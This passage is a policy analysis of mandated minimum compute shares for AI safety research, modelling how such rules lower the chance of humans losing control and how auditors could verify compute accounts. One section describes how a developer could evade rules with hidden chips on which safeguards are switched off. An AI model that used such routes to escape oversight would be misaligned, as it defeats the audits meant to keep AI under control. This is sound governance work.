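Requiring developers to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety research would provide only the computing power. Developers would still need people who know which experiments to run, and they would choose the projects themselves. Universities and independent laboratories would get nothing unless a developer donated to them. The requirement is therefore a poor replacement for grants, although it could support large experiments that no grant in the British programme could cover.

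### How safety research lowers later risk

Gan models a developer that initially spends 50% of its compute on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. The model covers the 18 months between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. A regulator tries to minimize the risk of humans permanently losing control, but may not cost customers more than a set amount or delay any advance by more than 12 months, because a longer delay could let a rival catch up.

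The danger has two parts. One grows with time, since a model in use has repeated chances to act against its developer. The other comes with each advance in capability, however quickly the developer makes it. Safety research builds up knowledge, *S*, which reduces both parts:

danger per month = (danger from time + danger from advances) × e^(−*S*).

Adding 0.69 to *S* halves the danger from then on. If the danger over the whole period totals *H*, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

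Tripling the compute for safety does not triple the knowledge. Gan assumes that half of normal learning needs no dedicated compute, such as what a developer learns by studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share. If that share rises from 5% to 14.8%, the speed of learning is multiplied by

½ + ½√(14.8 ÷ 5) = 1.36.

By the end of the 18 months, *S* is about 2.1 instead of 1.55, and the danger per month is 43% lower than it would have been.

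Early research helps most because it reduces the danger in all the months that follow. A discovery that halves the danger removes nearly half of the total if it comes in the first month, but only half of the last month's danger if it comes at the end of month 17. Customers also lose less when compute is diverted to research early, because the developer starts with an eighth of the compute it will have at the end, and its models are a tenth as useful for the same amount of compute.

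In this scenario, using 14.8% of compute for safety research throughout lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. For the same total cost to customers, the developer could start by using more than a third of its compute for safety and reduce the share in steps to 5%, which would lower the chance to 51%. If the chance were 25% to begin with, the same schedule would lower it to 14%, and if it were 5%, to 2.6%. In all three cases, the schedule removes about half of the cumulative hazard, which is the risk at each moment added up over the whole period.

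Customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. A simpler schedule does almost as well. If the developer spends 26% of its computing power on safety until it has made 30% of the progress, and 5% after that, the chance of catastrophe is 52%. A law could specify that schedule quite easily if officials could measure progress.

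A 51% chance of losing control would still be intolerable. A government that believed the higher figures would have good reason to stop development, not just to require a minimum amount of computing power for safety research.

### Whether customers or capability research should give way

If the compute for safety research comes from customers' share, every new capability still arrives on schedule, so this kind of safety rule does not help China catch up. Customers' share of compute falls from 45% to 35.2%, a 22% reduction, but they lose only 11.5% of the value of their compute because Gan assumes that they give up their least valuable uses first.

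Taking the compute from capability research removes 25% more danger for each percentage point moved, since slower progress gives researchers more time to learn before each advance. But each point delays the end of the period by about three days. Customers wait longer for better models and for the compute freed when capability research ends.

Which source sacrifices fewer services for the same reduction in danger therefore depends on how much of that compute customers could use. If they could use all of it, their share would jump to 95% at the end, so delay would sacrifice a lot of services. Taking compute from capability research would then remove 26% less danger than taking it from customers, for the same loss of services. If customers could never use more than 45%, delay would sacrifice few services, and taking compute from capability research would remove 32% more danger. The two sources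 are equally good if customers could use 63.5%, and customers are the better source only above that threshold.

The table compares constant shares when customers can never use more than 45%. The two safety rules cost customers the same amount.

| What gives way | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Chance of catastrophe | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% | None |
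| Customers | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% | None |
| Capability research | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 55% | 1.2 months |

The 63.5% threshold applies to a developer that starts with half of its compute in capability research. If the developer starts with more than about 64% there, it loses less by taking compute for safety research from capability research, however much compute customers could use later, because losing one percentage point from a larger share slows progress less.

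Anthropic appears to be above that level. According to Gan's reading of its stock market filing, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, up from at least 62% in 2025. Gan concludes that the compute for extra safety research should be taken from capability research rather than from customers, who already want more than Anthropic can supply.

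The figure supports that conclusion but does not prove it, because the 73% also includes free users, the company's own use of its models and some safety work. If these took more than nine percentage points, capability research would be below 64%, and customers could again be the cheaper source. The shares also change quickly. Research and development fell from an estimated three-quarters or so of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 to about half in 2025.

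A larger safety programme also strengthens the case for taking computing power from capability research, because customers would already have given up the uses they value least. In the main scenario, once customers lose more than about 30% of the value of their services to the programme, taking computing power from capability research sacrifices less value in every case than taking more from customers.

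If the law set only a minimum amount of computing power for safety research, developers would decide what to cut to meet it. A company racing its competitors would probably protect its capability research and serve fewer customers. A regulator that wanted developers to cut capability research instead would therefore need to cap it, or also set a minimum for serving customers.

### What the results depend on

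The 75% risk and the 18-month period come from an example by the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured either. The most important assumption is how productive safety research is. Gan sets this productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. If the research were only a quarter as productive and the underlying danger were the same, the chance would start at 98%, and raising safety research's share of computing power to 14.5% would lower it only to 97%. The model therefore estimates what a minimum share could achieve if safety research works, without providing evidence that it does.

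Gan also assumes that the danger ends after 18 months, for example because a highly capable AI that is still under control helps make its successors safe. If the danger continued at full strength, the same 14.5% share would leave the chance of catastrophe above 99%. The model includes only one developer, which obeys the rule, and leaves out how rivals would react.

The case for starting early is more robust, but it could fail if safety research became much more productive as AI improved. Shifting safety work later could be better only if that productivity more than tripled over the period. This is possible, since the AI Futures Project expects more capable models to help with the research.

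Whether the compute for safety research should come from customers or from capability research depends on how quickly extra compute loses its value to customers. If its value falls much faster than Gan assumes, taking compute from capability research causes the smaller loss in every case. If it falls more slowly, taking compute from customers does. The initial level of risk doesn't affect this choice, so people who disagree about the chance of catastrophe could still agree on who should give up the compute.

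### What an inspector can see

Verification means confirming another party's claims about what it has done. For frontier AI, these include claims about training runs, safety tests and the amount of compute a developer uses (United Nations, 2025). Total compute is the easiest to check, because inspectors can count chips. Cloud companies can also tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. Neither check shows whether an experiment is safety research.

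Developers do not yet keep the records an inspector would need. Anthropic manages its compute as a single pool and does not plan it by individual task. Its 6% estimate for safety came from labels it applied as best it could for one week.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, the full version of the November proposal, describe how such accounts could work:

1. The developer logs every computing job, including who ran it, on which chips, for how long and with what data.
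2. AI tools and staff sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that do not, and estimate how much compute was idle.
3. The developer publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capability research.
4. An outside auditor checks the result.

Dean and Larsen think a determined developer could cheat this basic system, but that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, it would matter little for a developer that uses half of its compute for capability research. But a developer limited to 5% could actually be using 11%, so a strict limit needs much better inspection than a loose one.

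Auditors also have to look for undisclosed compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a developer could use hidden chips to evade almost any rule on AI development, even one that only requires safeguards, because it could switch the safeguards off on those chips. A developer could also have another company use its models to produce training data and then buy the data. The AI Futures Project proposes banning such purchases, forbidding training on customers' data and protecting whistleblowers.

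Under the White House accord, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are due to hire safety auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord does not require any compute for safety research, but the auditors could also check developers' compute accounts. This would be a sensible first step because it would show whether the accounts were reliable before any law depended on them.

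### When safety research also makes models more capable

Like a tax credit for safety research, a required minimum tempts developers to relabel ordinary work as safety research. Work that improves both safety and capabilities is a harder problem. For example, training a model to follow instructions reliably can also make it better at AI research.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose counting doubtful cases as capability research because they think missing work that speeds up AI is worse than including some that doesn't. They would largely ignore projects that use little compute. This approach suits a cap on capability research. But if developers had to spend a minimum amount of compute on safety research, the same definition would give them no credit for useful safety work with a commercial benefit, so they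 might do less of it.

The AI Futures Project would avoid most of this sorting by requiring developers to publish the code and results of all work that counts towards the minimum. Suppose a developer uses $100 million of its safety compute to find a better training method. The method might be worth $150 million if kept secret but only $40 million once competitors have it. If the developer had to publish the method, passing this work off as safety research would lose money instead of making a profit. The auditor would mainly have to check that the developer had published everything.

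Publishing this research has drawbacks. A developer might keep its best models and methods out of the research to protect its secrets, which would make the findings less useful. Any findings that improved capabilities would also reach every competitor, including those in China. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a minimum of about 5% of computing power, let auditors approve some redactions, and move towards 25% only if the work improved safety without advancing capabilities too much.

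The harm from this overlap depends on the other limits. In one of Gan's cases, each unit of safety compute advances capabilities as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research would. Raising safety's share from 5% to 14.5% then does as much for capabilities as adding 1.9 percentage points to a capability share of 50%. The chance of catastrophe ends up at 59% instead of 58%.

The AI Futures Project assumes the same rate, but its plan leaves only 5% of computing power for capability research. Using 25% for safety would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% on capability research, doubling the effective total to 10%. By Gan's formula, progress would be about 41% faster than the plan intended.

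A regulator can also require more safety research if that research speeds up progress, because customers then get better models sooner, which makes up for some of the compute they lose. Gan finds that a regulator who knew about this effect in advance could require more safety research at the same cost and lower the chance of catastrophe by about another five percentage points. It is therefore worth having auditors spend some time identifying which safety work speeds up progress.

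### Rules on inputs and rules on results

A minimum share is a rule on inputs, so a developer could comply by running huge experiments and learning little from them. A rule on results would instead limit the risk and let the developer decide how to stay below the limit. The AI Futures Project considers this the better approach if regulators can do it well. Such a rule would reward a company for withdrawing a misbehaving model or choosing a safer but slower design, neither of which counts toward a minimum share of compute. It would also slow AI most when the danger was greatest, whereas fixed shares add most of the extra time early on.

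The difficulty is measuring the risk. The AI Futures Project gives an example of a ceiling of roughly 1% a month for each company. That sounds strict, but if three companies stayed at the ceiling for 17 months, the chance of a catastrophe would be

1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) = 40%.

An assessor who mistook 2% for 1% would allow a chance of 64%, and nobody can currently tell those two risks apart.

Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to approve the next model, so they would probably give dangerous models official approval. A required share of computing power for safety research is easier to check. It also applies equally to every company, which makes it harder for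 a government to punish one it dislikes.

IFP, an American think tank, suggests combining the two approaches. The government would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research could create severe risks. If developers passed a set threshold, the government would encourage them to move compute into safety research or wider use of existing models. The plan would place no burden on developers until there was evidence of danger, but it would fail if tests did not detect that the threshold had been passed or if the accounting system was not ready in time.

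A published minimum of about 5% is easier to justify now than one of 25%. If Anthropic's research takes 73% of its compute and 6% of that goes to safety, it already spends about 4% of the total on safety, so starting at 5% would require only a small increase. Regulators would mainly use the minimum to test whether developers can account honestly for their compute and whether the published work is good. Because early research is the most valuable, they should run that test before AI can automate its own development. They would still need the power to block a dangerous model, since a developer could meet any compute quota and build one anyway.
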